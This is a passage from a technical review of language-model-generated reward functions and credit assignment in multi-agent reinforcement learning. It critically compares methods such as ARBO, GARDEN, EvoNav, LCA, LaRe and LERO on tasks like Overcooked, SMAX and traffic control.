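| Fuel only, speed | 11,018 | 10,594 | 10,656 | −3.3% |
| Fuel only, both | 11,115 | 10,009 | 11,904 | +7.1% |
| Fuel and delay, waiting | 0.610 | 0.715 | 0.716 | +17.4% |
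| Fuel and delay, speed | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.435 | +14.6% |
| Fuel and delay, both | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.483 | +21.0% |

The new rewards did better than the human ones in five of the six scenarios, and by an average of 11.6 per cent across all six. Wei and colleagues report 10 per cent because they calculated most of their percentages by dividing the difference by the new reward's score instead of the human reward's. Reinforcement-learning researchers who had also designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, which makes them a serious baseline. Eureka, run with prompts adapted to trucks and the same number of search rounds, produced rewards that did worse than the human ones in every fuel-only scenario and better in every scenario that also counted delay. This pattern supports the idea that automated search helps most when a designer must balance several objectives.

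Wei and colleagues trained with each reward five times, which makes their evidence stronger than that from Overcooked. However, their table contains the best values rather than the averages of the five runs, so small gaps are weak evidence. In the scenario with fuel, delay and waiting, the new reward beat Eureka's by only 0.0005. When they started both search methods from the same initial programs, Eureka's revision prompt produced comparable rewards in two scenarios and worse ones in four.

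Even the best rewards probably achieved much less than was possible. Trucks that can both wait and change speed appear to have every option available to trucks in the waiting scenarios, so they should be able to do at least as well, but they did far worse with all three kinds of reward. The learner may have struggled with the larger choice of actions, and 20 attempts at a better reward did not overcome that.

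### Robots that handle objects together

*ReMAC* applies the loop to robots that must manipulate objects as a team. Its upper level keeps a population of reward functions, and its lower level trains the robots with each one. The upper level improves the functions from the perspectives of both the whole team and the individual agent. When two arms lift a table, for example, a team term could reward keeping the table horizontal, while an individual term could reward each arm for gripping it firmly.

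*ReMAC* also introduces ManiCraft, a benchmark for such tasks, because existing multi-agent benchmarks seldom involve joint manipulation. According to the paper's abstract, the generated rewards outperform those designed by human experts, but the abstract gives no figures. The same researchers built the method and the benchmark, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

*CRAFT* (2025) uses a language model to divide a long task into a sequence of subtasks and write a reward for each. A model that can interpret images guides revisions to the rewards. *CRAFT* trains several four-legged robots to navigate and two robot arms to manipulate objects, and its navigation policy also worked on real robots. Splitting the task shortens the chain of actions that a team must complete before it earns a reward. However, a team trained this way can master every subtask and still handle the transitions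 between them badly.

### Ranking rewards without a full training run

Since testing each candidate requires a training run, several methods try to reject bad rewards earlier. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) introduced CARD, which applies a new reward to episodes already recorded from the simulator. If the reward does not rank successful episodes above failed ones, the language model revises it without training agents on it. Su and colleagues describe this test as a language model judging the behaviour, but it is a numerical comparison.

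In the kitchen, such a test could catch a program that rewards every onion pickup and so gives its highest total to a cook who repeatedly picks onions up and puts them down. The test needs recordings of success, which may not exist at the start of a task with a sparse reward. It also covers only recorded behaviour, so it may miss a different way to collect the reward that a newly trained team discovers.

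*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for reward functions for a single robot that must cross a space containing up to 20 moving people. The search has three stages, each requiring more computation than the last.

| Stage | Test of each reward | Rounds, with eight candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ranking of stored trajectories, no training | 10 |
| 2 | training a small policy for 8,000 steps | 16 |
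| 3 | training the full policy for 10 million steps | 3 |

The first stage uses 100 recorded scenarios with 10 trajectories each. A simple rule ranks the trajectories by success, then progress, then collisions, and the candidate reward ranks them too. The candidate's score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Each round takes only minutes on an ordinary processor.

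In the version where people could change their destinations, the final reward brought the robot safely to its goal in 93.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 91.4 per cent for CARD's reward, 89.4 for a hand-written one and 86.7 for Eureka's. Most of the gain came before the compute-heavy stage of full training. The best reward reached 90.1 per cent after stage 1 and 92.9 after stage 2. Full training raised success by only another 0.3 percentage points, although it also reduced collisions from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent.

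Zhao and colleagues conclude that tests that need little compute predict the results of full training. Their main evidence is that the candidates' scores have a similar distribution at each stage, with most near the top. This does not show that the same candidates do well each time, because even with identical distributions, the best reward in one stage could be the worst in another. The rewards from stages 1 and 2 already produced good policies, which is more convincing evidence.

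Short tests are riskier for a team with a sparse reward. After a few thousand steps, every pair of cooks may still have delivered nothing, and then the task score cannot rank the candidate rewards. Urgun and Gungor had already shortened their test to 21 iterations, and in Forced Coordination the team without shaping often scored zero early in training. A short run also favours rewards that speed up the first deliveries, which may not produce the best final team. The full training run that confirms the choice covers only one layout and one team size, so a new kitchen may require another search. *GARDEN* designs one reward for a whole family of scenarios to avoid repeating the search.

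## Agents that investigate training runs and write one reward for many scenarios

In the reward searches described so far, a programmer decides in advance what information the language model receives about each trained team. Urgun and Gungor's model, for example, receives the earlier programs, their scores and three diagnostics. If the cooks fail for a reason that the scores and diagnostics do not capture, the model can only guess at it. In two papers from the autumn of 2026, the model can instead open files, run commands and write its own analysis programs, and it chooses what to inspect before it writes a reward. Researchers usually call such a model an agent, although it designs the training and is not a member of the team.

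### Results that scripted searches never reuse

Most reward searches still follow a fixed procedure. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to choose which reward in its search tree to extend. The language model then follows one of five fixed instructions, such as changing the weights, borrowing parts from high-scoring rewards or trying a different idea. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards and gives the model three roles: finding new ideas, making cautious refinements and recombining good rewards. A schedule gradually shifts the 16 attempts in each round from finding new ideas towards the other two roles.

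Li and colleagues tracked the candidates in a tree search like RF-Agent's. Across seven tasks for a pair of robot hands, 77 per cent of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Testing each candidate took about an hour, so the searches spent roughly 500 hours producing results that the model never saw. Most attempts in any search fail, so those hours were wasted only if a model could have learned something from the results.

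### ARBO: a complete record and a separate notebook

Li and colleagues built Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization (ARBO) to make use of those results. Black-box optimisation means searching for the highest-scoring option when the only way to learn an option's score is to test it. In ARBO, each test is a full training run. Each round has four steps.

1. A fixed schedule tells the model either to explore or to refine.
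2. The model searches the record of past attempts, writes a batch of reward programs and updates its notes.
3. Separate software trains a policy with each program and scores it on the task's own metric.
4. The software adds each program to the record, together with its score, the training curve of every reward term and any error message.

The model can read the record but cannot change it or run the scoring software, so it cannot improve its results by editing them. It writes its diagnoses and plans in the notes, a separate file that it overwrites every round. A wrong diagnosis can mislead the model in the next round, but the model can still use the original results to correct it.

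For the first five rounds, the schedule requires rewards that differ in structure, not just in their constants. After that, the model refines the best reward. If 20 refinement rounds in a row bring no improvement, the model returns to exploration for up to five rounds. Li and colleagues did not let the model choose when to explore because it might keep refining the same reward.

The paper compares ARBO with five scripted methods, using the same language model and number of candidates for each. On ten tasks for two robot hands, ARBO's rewards reached an average success rate of 91.8 per cent. The five scripted methods averaged 70.7 per cent, and the paper's headline gain of 29.9 per cent is relative to that average. The gain over the best of them, Eureka at 79.2 per cent, is 16 per cent.

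Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system on one task from each of four fields: robot hands, walking robots, a power grid and traffic signals. On all four tasks, removing the full record did more harm than removing the notes. Having software select records for the model, for instance by their similarity to the current problem, usually did less harm but still limited the gains. This is fair evidence that access to the whole history helps, though it doesn't separate the value of the failures from that of the successes. ARBO also needs a strong model, since the search achieved almost nothing with one that does not reason before it answers.

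### ARBO on traffic signals

Little of this evidence concerns teams. The two robot hands share one policy, and the walking robots and the power grid each have a single controller. The only tasks with several learners are three of the four traffic tasks: Cologne8 with eight signals, Ingolstadt7 with seven and an artificial grid with 16. The fourth, Cologne1, has one signal. Each signal learns independently, using its own part of the reward, and the signals do not communicate, so any incentive to coordinate has to come from the reward.

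The agentic search had no advantage on these networks. All six methods finished at nearly the same level, and ARBO's final result was 0.95 times the average of the scripted methods. Although its typical candidate was better than theirs, its best candidate was not. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of advantage to the frequent feedback in traffic control, where delay can be measured at every step and even simple searches find good rewards. On the power grid, which gives the least feedback, ARBO scored nearly three times the scripted average.

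The traffic score also favors lucky runs, because it is the average delay in the best of 40 training episodes and every candidate in the search trained with the same single seed. However, Li and colleagues retrained the chosen rewards with five other seeds.

### How GARDEN designs a reward for a family of scenarios

ARBO, like the scripted methods, designs each reward for the task it will be used on. *GARDEN* (Urgun, October 2026) tests whether one reward can serve a family of cooperative scenarios, including some that the model never saw while designing it. Scenarios in a family share the same rules but differ in layout, team size or unit types. Urgun split two families into development scenarios and scenarios held back for the final test.

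| Family | Development | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Cramped Room, an adapted Bottleneck, Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit |
| SMAX | 3s5z vs 3s6z (8 units against 9), 5m vs 6m, SMACv2 5 units | 10m vs 11m, SMACv2 10 units |

The names with "m" describe battles between marines, so in 10m vs 11m the trained team has one fewer marine than its opponent. In the SMACv2 scenarios, unit types and starting positions change at random in every episode.

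A reward program in GARDEN has the form

(ρₜ, hₜ₊₁) = R(sₜ, **a**ₜ, sₜ₊₁, rₜ, hₜ)

The program reads the state before and after the joint action, the action itself, the task reward rₜ and a memory hₜ. It returns a list ρₜ with one shaping value per team member, and an updated memory. The memory has a limited size and resets after every episode. In a kitchen, it could record which cook filled a pot so that the program can credit that cook when the soup is ready. During training, the shaping values replace the native shaping. They are multiplied by 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.01 in SMAX, then added to the task reward.

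The program does not receive the scenario's name, but it could still identify the scenario from the walls or the number of units and behave differently in each development scenario. This would not help in a new scenario. GARDEN has no rule against it and relies on the final test to expose it.

For each family, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote six programs in three generations of two. It wrote the two programs in each generation in separate sessions. Each session had access to everything from earlier generations but not to the other session's work. In each session, the model could read the source code of the simulator and the learner, the native shaping, recorded episodes, training losses and saved policies. It had no checklist of things to examine. It could also test draft rewards in up to two trial runs.

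*GARDEN* then leaves the choice among the six programs to a formula:

S(R) = (1/|D|) · Σ_(m in D) (Jₘ(R) − Jₘⁿᵃᵗ) / max(|Jₘⁿᵃᵗ|, 1)

D is the set of development scenarios, Jₘ(R) is the average task return in scenario m after training with program R, and Jₘⁿᵃᵗ is the return after training with native shaping. In Overcooked, native returns are normally well above 1, so the formula averages the relative improvements, and a rise from 100 to 150 counts as 0.5. In SMAX, the return is the win rate, which never exceeds 1, so the formula averages the plain differences in win rate.

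Relative improvements give great weight to scenarios where native shaping does badly. For example, a candidate that quadruples a return of 10 in one kitchen and halves the returns in the other two scores (3 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.67, which beats a candidate that raises all three returns by half. A candidate's worst result in a single scenario is used only to break ties.

Urgun froze the winning program and recorded a fingerprint of its code so that any later change could be detected. New teams then trained from scratch on the held-back scenarios, ten with the frozen reward and ten with native shaping, using the same ten seeds for both. No trained policy carries over, so the test measures whether the reward can be reused.

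### What the model found in the training records

*GARDEN* describes two investigations from the development phase. In one, set in the Bottleneck kitchen, the model wrote a program to analyse recorded episodes of a team trained with native shaping. The second pot had stayed empty in all eight 400-step recordings. The model then wrote a reward that took account of which ingredients the kitchen needed, measured routes around walls instead of through them, and shared part of the credit for cooking between the two cooks. A team trained with this reward used both pots and averaged 12 deliveries instead of nine. In a separate test of 64 episodes, its return was 33.5 per cent higher than with native shaping.

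A report of average returns would not have shown the empty pot. ARBO's model would not have found it either unless somebody had chosen to log it, because its record contains scores, curves and error messages but no recordings of behaviour. However, the experiment does not show which of the changes helped.

The other investigation began after a team trained with the first draft of the reward won only 22 of 256 test battles in 5m vs 6m. The model examined the battles and found that units sometimes did not fire when they could have. It removed the penalty that each unit received for its own losses, kept a shared incentive to preserve the team, and revised the terms for attack, evasion and the end of the battle. A new team trained with the same seed and number of steps won 238 of 256. One plausible explanation is that the individual penalty had led the marines to hang back, which hurts a team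 that is already outnumbered.

These cases show that the model can turn an observation into a much better reward. But they are selected examples with one seed each, and neither draft was the program that Urgun finally tested. The rise from 22 wins was large partly because the first draft was so bad.

### Results on unseen scenarios

The Overcooked figures in the table are percentages of the average return with native shaping, and the SMAX figures are win rates in per cent. The ± values are standard errors over ten seeds.

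| Held-back scenario | Native shaping | GARDEN | Fixed diagnostics | Eureka-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 100.0 ± 3.4 | 158.2 ± 6.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Counter Circuit | 100.0 ± 4.3 | 152.5 ± 15.8 | not tested | not tested |
| 10m vs 11m | 27.3 ± 1.0 | 96.1 ± 0.9 | 91.2 ± 0.7 | 87.6 ± 0.9 |
| SMACv2 10 units | 74.6 ± 1.8 | 83.6 ± 0.9 | 77.1 ± 0.9 | 70.8 ± 0.9 |
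| SMAX average | 51.0 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 79.2 |

The frozen rewards beat native shaping in all four scenarios, by 58.2 and 52.5 per cent in the kitchens and by 68.8 and 9.0 percentage points in the battles. All four differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that a reward written for some scenarios can help in related ones. Few earlier studies of model-written rewards tested this.

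Individual teams varied widely in Counter Circuit. A standard error of 15.8 over ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 50 points, which is half the native return. A single team trained with this reward could score far from the average.

The two right-hand columns of the table show control searches, which Urgun ran only for SMAX. They used the same language model, learner, selection formula, number of candidates and limit on trial runs, but the model had no tools. In the "fixed diagnostics" search, the model received the earlier designs and standard reports of returns, learning curves, losses and similar statistics. In the Eureka-inspired search, it refined the best reward from the previous generation, using feedback on the task and on each part of the reward.

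In 10m vs 11m, the Eureka-inspired reward raised the win rate by 60 points and GARDEN raised it by 69. Most of GARDEN's gain therefore came from replacing the native shaping with a model-written reward, and less came from anything specific to GARDEN. The native shaping in SMAX only rewards damage to the enemy, and Rutherford and colleagues had noted that this battle is much harder in SMAX than in the original StarCraft version. An expert who spent a day writing a reward for outnumbered marines might also have done much better than the native shaping.

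The Eureka-inspired reward's advantage did not carry over to the randomised battles, where agents trained with it won 70.8 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for native shaping. The difference is just under two standard errors, so it could be chance. But the same reward had tripled the win rate in the other battle, and somebody who looked only at the average of 79.2 per cent would have thought it helped in both. A team that reuses a reward needs to compare it with native shaping in each new scenario.

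### Doubts about the comparisons

Urgun acknowledges that GARDEN differs from the control searches in its access to evidence, its use of past designs, and the amount of work the model does, with 155 calls for GARDEN against 18 for each control. GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over fixed diagnostics could come from looking at recorded battles, as the paper suggests, or from the extra calls. A control with no tools but as many calls would help to separate these two explanations.

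The Overcooked results depend on an unusual baseline, in which Urgun kept the native shaping rewards constant throughout training. The cooks receive 3 points for each ingredient added, 3 for each useful dish and 5 for each soup lifted out of the pot. A three-onion soup therefore earns them 17 shaping points between them, on top of the 20 that each receives for the delivery. The reference setup in JaxMARL fades the shaping rewards out, as Carroll and colleagues did and as *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) still does. *CooT* (2025), a paper on coordinating with unfamiliar partners, warns that training with shaping and testing without it can seriously reduce performance.

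Constant weights are fair in that they treat the native and generated rewards alike, but native shaping was designed as a temporary aid. The gains of 58.2 and 52.5 per cent might shrink against a baseline that fades it out. *GARDEN* also reports the kitchen results only as percentages, so readers cannot compare them with returns in other papers.

Urgun had examined one of the two held-back SMAX scenarios in pilot experiments before settling the division of scenarios and the length of training, so the paper describes the study as "pilot-informed" rather than blind. Restrictions on files and commands kept the model from accessing the held-back scenarios during the search. Both benchmarks are public, however, so the model may have come across these scenarios in the text it was trained on.

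The new scenarios also closely resemble the old ones. Moving from 5m vs 6m to 10m vs 11m doubles the size of the team, but the units are the same kind and the team is still outnumbered by one. The experiment does not show how well the reward would work with a much larger team or a new kind of task.

Finally, the study compares only rewards, but there are other ways to help a team explore. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations but withhold that bonus when it would harm the team's task performance. Their method uses no language model, and they report that it improves on strong baselines on SMAX. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly.

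### Variation between seeds and variation between searches

Ten seeds show how reliably one particular reward trains a good team. They do not show how reliably the method finds such a reward, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt and a second search could end with another program. Suppose that a researcher runs m complete searches and trains n teams with each resulting reward. If the searches and the seeds vary independently, the variance of the average result is

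σ²_search / m + σ²_seed / (m · n)

Adding seeds reduces only the second term. GARDEN has m = 1 and n = 10, so its standard errors do not measure variation between searches, as stated in the paper.

That variation can be considerable. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026), a study of automated robot design, ran one complete search three times with the same training seed and got final scores of 57,561, 55,260 and 64,253. The best score was 16 per cent higher than the worst. *SwarmResearch* (2026), which uses language models for open-ended discovery, warns that some methods may need more than five runs on some tasks before their average is stable. The variation was smaller in *OpenJarvis* (2026), where a model searches for better configurations of a personal assistant. The results of three searches had a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with gains of 13 to 32 points.

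Nobody has measured how much the performance of SMAX rewards varies from one search to another. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the gap between two single searches would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over fixed diagnostics would be unremarkable, and its lead of 10.7 over the Eureka-inspired search would be only suggestive. Its lead of 38.9 over native shaping would still be convincing. The evidence that model-written rewards can transfer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that free investigation is the best way to write them.

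Results for single robots also call for caution because the ranking of search methods changes from one paper to the next. RF-Agent scored well above Eureka in tests by Chang and colleagues but well below it in tests by Li and colleagues. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods in shared code, with equal training budgets and repeated searches. REvolve, which evolves a population of rewards, was the strongest overall, although it came fourth of the five scripted methods in Li and colleagues' hand tasks. No other method was consistently ahead.

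The same study tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. Two of the four are relevant to GARDEN. Showing the model the last four turns of its history improved the results, which is consistent with the argument for keeping records. Giving it summarised feedback also improved them, which suggests that raw evidence is not always better than a good report.

A similar test of GARDEN would be affordable, at about $350 plus the cost of GPT-6 Sol's output. It would run five searches with each of the three SMAX methods, then train ten seeds for every reward on both held-back scenarios. This would take up to about 130 GPU-hours if each training run lasted ten minutes. The $350 covers the GPU time at a dollar an hour and GPT-6 Sol's input tokens.

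## Dividing the reward among team members

GARDEN's reward programs can give each agent a different reward, but the search scores a program only by the whole team's results, without checking whether each agent's reward reflects its contribution. Other methods focus on dividing the reward among agents, which can be done with or without a language model.

### Why equal shares teach slowly

Suppose three robots work in a warehouse. Lifting a load takes at least two of them and earns the team 10 points. If all three receive the same reward, a robot that stands idle while the others lift earns as much as they do. Giving each robot a third of the points would make the rewards smaller, but the idle robot would still earn as much as the others.

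The shared reward favours lifting on average. If each robot initially lifts at random half the time, a robot that lifts gets the reward whenever at least one of the others also lifts, so it averages 7.5 points. A robot that idles gets the reward only when both others lift, so it averages 2.5. The learner can detect this 5-point gap by averaging over enough attempts.

The gap is harder to detect in a larger team. If ten such groups work on ten loads and all 30 robots receive the total, lifting is still worth 5 points more than idling. But the standard deviation of each robot's reward is now almost 16 points, mostly because of what happens to the other nine loads. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio.

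Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how fast anyone can learn from a shared reward. In their example, n agents each choose between a right and a wrong action, and the team reward is the share of agents who chose correctly. This reward has only n + 1 possible values, so one trial reveals little about n separate choices. In the worst case, a learner needs at least

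(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials to get close to the best policy. Bagnell and Ng suggest that 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. That figure leaves out the constant and the logarithm, and the formula itself guarantees only about 2,800 days. If the learner sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of n.

This faster rate assumes that the team reward is a sum of individual rewards. The warehouse reward is not such a sum, because no robot can lift part of the load alone.

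### The difference reward

The difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened without agent i:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is the joint action and G is the team reward. In the warehouse, "without i" means that robot i stands idle while the others act as before. Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility" in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999).

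| Who lifts | Team reward | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| All three | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Robot 1 only | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

When robots 1 and 2 lift, each gets the full 10 points because the load would have stayed on the floor without that robot, and the idle robot gets nothing. The credits add up to 20, so they do not literally divide the 10 points. They are also deliberately unequal, with a payoff imbalance of 0.5 by Urgun and Gungor's measure.

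The subtracted term does not depend on what robot i did, so any change of action that raises D_i raises the team reward by the same amount. Lifting is still worth 5 points more on average. In the warehouse with ten loads, the other nine cancel out, so a learner could detect the 5-point gap with about a twentieth as many trials.

The other two rows show the weakness of the method. When all three robots lift, any one of them could stop without consequence, so every difference is zero even though the team succeeded. When one robot lifts alone, it gets no credit, even though it needed only one partner to succeed. *D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) addressed the second problem by adding imagined copies of an agent and measuring how the team's score changes. A copy of robot 1 would lift the load with it, so robot 1 earns credit for trying. Adding copies doesn't help when all three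 lift, because a fourth robot would change nothing.

Computing a difference reward requires a simulator that can rerun an earlier moment once for each agent. Moghaddasi (2026) built one for *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. In the simulator, eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a spreading fire. At every training step, the software replays the fire without one agent's water or firebreak, using the same random events. That agent's reward is the burning that its action prevented in that step.

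With MAPPO and eight seeds, these rewards lowered the burn score, which measures how much and how long the map burns, from 26.6 per cent under a shared reward to 20.9 per cent. They beat a simpler individual reward for treating cells on or next to the fire in all eight comparisons. Moghaddasi also tested critics that learn to estimate each agent's credit instead of computing it. Teams trained with these critics did no better than teams trained with the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's return well, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying the fire.

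Value factorisation instead makes credit assignment part of learning, as in QMIX and the simpler VDN (value decomposition networks). VDN adds up one value per agent to get the team's value. Training on the team reward adjusts all the individual values together, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each agent.

### Learning each agent's reward from rankings

A language model can judge an agent's contribution from a description of the situation, without replaying it. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgments in LLM-guided credit assignment (LCA), which has five steps.

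1. Software samples pairs of successive states from the simulator.
2. It describes each pair from one agent's point of view, labelling that agent "ego" and the others "teammates".
3. The language model decides whether the ego agent's action was right for the team. If so, it ranks the later state above the earlier one, and otherwise below it.
4. A small network learns from these rankings to give each state a score σᵢ for agent i.
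5. The learner trains the agents, using changes in the scores as rewards.

Suppose one agent walks towards a switch while its partner wanders off. The step then counts as progress in the first agent's ranking and as a setback in its partner's. A single ranking of the joint step would have to weigh the progress against the setback.

The network treats the rankings as noisy evidence. It sets the probability that the model prefers state b to state a at

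P(b above a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(σᵢ(b) − σᵢ(a))))

and adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the rankings as well as possible. The reward for a step is then

rᵢ = σᵢ(after) − σᵢ(before)

except that an agent that stays still receives zero. If the model contradicts itself and prefers each state half the time, the best fit gives both states the same score, so the reward is zero. If it prefers the later state in three queries out of four, the best fit for that pair is a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. Doubtful judgments thus have less influence than consistent ones. But a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain, and repeating the query doesn't help.

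The language model is no longer needed once the scoring network is trained. The network supplies the rewards while the policies train, and the finished policies run without either one. Lin and colleagues used the language model to rank between 1,000 and 4,400 pairs per environment. At the price assumed earlier for a short call to a cheap current model, 4,400 calls would cost about 66 cents.

They tested LCA in three environments. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to open a door, and one agent must then reach a target. In Victim-Rubble, one agent treats victims and the other clears the rubble that blocks the way to some victims. In Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to push a ball from right to left. The table shows the results with one query per pair.

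| Environment | Training steps | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Switch | 250,000 | best possible return | slower learning | no useful policy |
| Victim-Rubble | 210,000 | best possible return | best possible return | best possible return |
| Pistonball | 18,000 | slower, but some useful policies | best possible return | best possible return |

The largest model, GPT-4o, had some trouble with the physics of the pistons, while the smallest model ranked the piston states well.

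LCA learned faster than QMIX, VDN and MAPPO with the team reward. It also learned faster than MAPPO with extra hand-written individual rewards, which the researchers tested in the first two environments. These results show that LCA learned faster, but not that it produced a better final team. Lin and colleagues report that QMIX and VDN improved much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, after the comparison had ended. The experiments used only three seeds, and LCA trained with independent PPO rather than MAPPO.

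The experiments also leave open how much dividing the reward contributed. LCA's rewards are both frequent and individual, while the baselines' rewards for success are rare. A comparison with a frequent reward shared equally by all agents would have separated the two effects. People also wrote much of the coordination into the prompts. For example, the Victim-Rubble prompt describes which rubble blocks which passage and states that the medical agent should start with the victims it can already reach.

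To test the effect of wrong rankings, Lin and colleagues randomly flipped some of the rankings produced by a human-written rule. In Two-Switch, training failed with 70 per cent of the rankings correct and one query per pair. Four queries per pair at the same accuracy produced some useful policies, and four queries at 80 per cent accuracy achieved the best possible return.

If each answer is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, most of four answers will be wrong for only 2.7 per cent of pairs, and the answers will tie for 15 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy, wrong majorities rise to 8.4 per cent. Real models' errors are not independent, so the same number of queries may help less. Even so, asking the compressed Llama model twice instead of once was enough to reach the best possible return in Two-Switch.

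### Latent reward: the model lists the factors and data set the weights

LCA relies on the language model to judge every sampled step. LaRe, the method introduced in *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), instead has the model write code once, at the start, and uses the results of training to correct it. LaRe is designed for tasks in which the team receives a single total reward at the end of each episode.

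GPT-4o writes a function φ that turns an observation and an action into a short list of factors. For a humanoid robot that must stand up, the factors included the height of its torso, the steadiness of its movements and the force in its joints. A second network, the decoder f, converts the factors into a reward for each step. Training adjusts the decoder to minimise

(R(τ) − Σₜ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))²

where R(τ) is the total for episode τ. The predicted rewards should therefore add up to the total that the environment paid. In a team, the decoder can score every agent separately at every step. The policies train on these predicted rewards while the decoder continues to learn.

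Unlike an ordinary reward program, this method doesn't require the language model to specify how much each factor matters. It also gives the decoder fewer irrelevant details to reward by mistake than the raw state would. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find a hidden door button in a room with an easily reached light switch. Early in training, most successful episodes also include turning on the light, so a decoder that receives the whole state may reward the light. If the language model leaves the light out of the factors, the decoder can't make that mistake, but it also can't recover a relevant factor that the language model omitted.

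Adding up individual scores has limits when agents depend on each other. In the warehouse, suppose the only factor is whether a robot is lifting, and each robot lifts half the time. The best fit gives a lifting robot 5 points more than an idle one in every situation, even when two others are already lifting. This difference is the average value of lifting, which is useful early in training, but it does not distinguish the two robots that are needed from the one that isn't. To make that distinction, the language model would need to write a factor that also depends on what a robot's teammates do, such as "lifting while exactly one other robot lifts".

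To reduce the effect of a single bad answer, GPT-4o writes five versions of the function and then merges them into a sixth. Software runs the merged function on randomly collected states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the code works. In Cooperative Navigation, where agents must spread out to cover landmarks, none of the functions ran without this check. The merged functions for that task reduced 26 observed numbers to between five and six factors on average.

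Qu and colleagues tested LaRe in Cooperative Navigation and in Predator-Prey, where agents chase faster prey, with 6, 15 and 30 agents and five seeds. LaRe outperformed six other ways of spreading an episode's total reward over its steps, including two designed for teams. Agents trained with LaRe did about as well as agents trained with the true individual rewards at every step, and sometimes better. Performance fell sharply when the researchers averaged the predicted rewards across the team at each step. This comparison is the most direct evidence about dividing the reward from any of the three language-model methods, because it removes the division but keeps the frequent feedback.

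However, these tasks suit the method because the researchers modified them so that the team's total reward was exactly the sum of the individual rewards. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, LaRe used QMIX, which in this setup needed one common reward for the whole team. LaRe still beat the other methods on three maps, but on a map with mixed unit types, all the methods, including LaRe, performed much worse than QMIX trained with the true step-by-step reward. Qu and colleagues suggest this was partly because the reward was not divided among agents.

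LaRe again matched training on the true rewards in a new task, invented to rule out GPT-4o having simply remembered a solution. Three agents had to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. In a separate comparison, LaRe beat rewards written entirely by the language model, which supports learning the weights from data.

None of this shows directly that the decoder credits the right agent. Moghaddasi's fire-fighting critics also fitted the team's return well, but the credit they assigned was wrong by a factor of at least nine, so the decoder's credit needs the same kind of check.

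### LERO: hybrid rewards and extra observations

Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, combine a divided reward with new inputs for the agents. The language model writes an individual reward and a team reward, and each agent receives a mixture:

Rᵢ = αᵢ · R_local + (1 − αᵢ) · R_global

With αᵢ = 0, every agent receives the same team reward. A larger αᵢ gives more weight to an agent's own contribution, but it can also lead teammates to work against each other.

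The model also writes an observation function, which calculates extra features and adds them to each agent's observations. A typical feature is the distance to a landmark, which an agent would otherwise have to work out from coordinates.

An evolutionary search like Urgun and Gungor's improves both programs. In each of four rounds, o3-mini writes three candidates, and the learner trains a team with each for 30,000 steps. One search therefore needs 12 short training runs and about 24 model calls, if o3-mini writes each reward and each observation function separately.

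Wei, Shan and Li tested LERO on two small navigation tasks. In Simple Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks. In Simple Reference, two agents must each guide the other to a landmark through a communication channel. The table shows the percentage of landmarks covered when the evolved reward and the evolved observation function are used separately and together.

| Task and learner | Native | Reward only | Observations only | Both |
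|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, MAPPO | 24.0 | 32.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Spread, VDN | 38.0 | 36.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Spread, QMIX | 24.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Reference, MAPPO | 23.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Reference, VDN | 23.0 | 38.0 | not reported | 83.0 |
| Reference, QMIX | 29.0 | 31.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 |

The complete method always beat the native setup, but most of the gain came from the observations. In four of the five rows that allow a comparison, adding the evolved reward to the evolved observations left the results identical to the decimal place. This would be unlikely if the teams had trained with different rewards, so the full search may have ended with the native reward in those cases, or the table may reuse some results.

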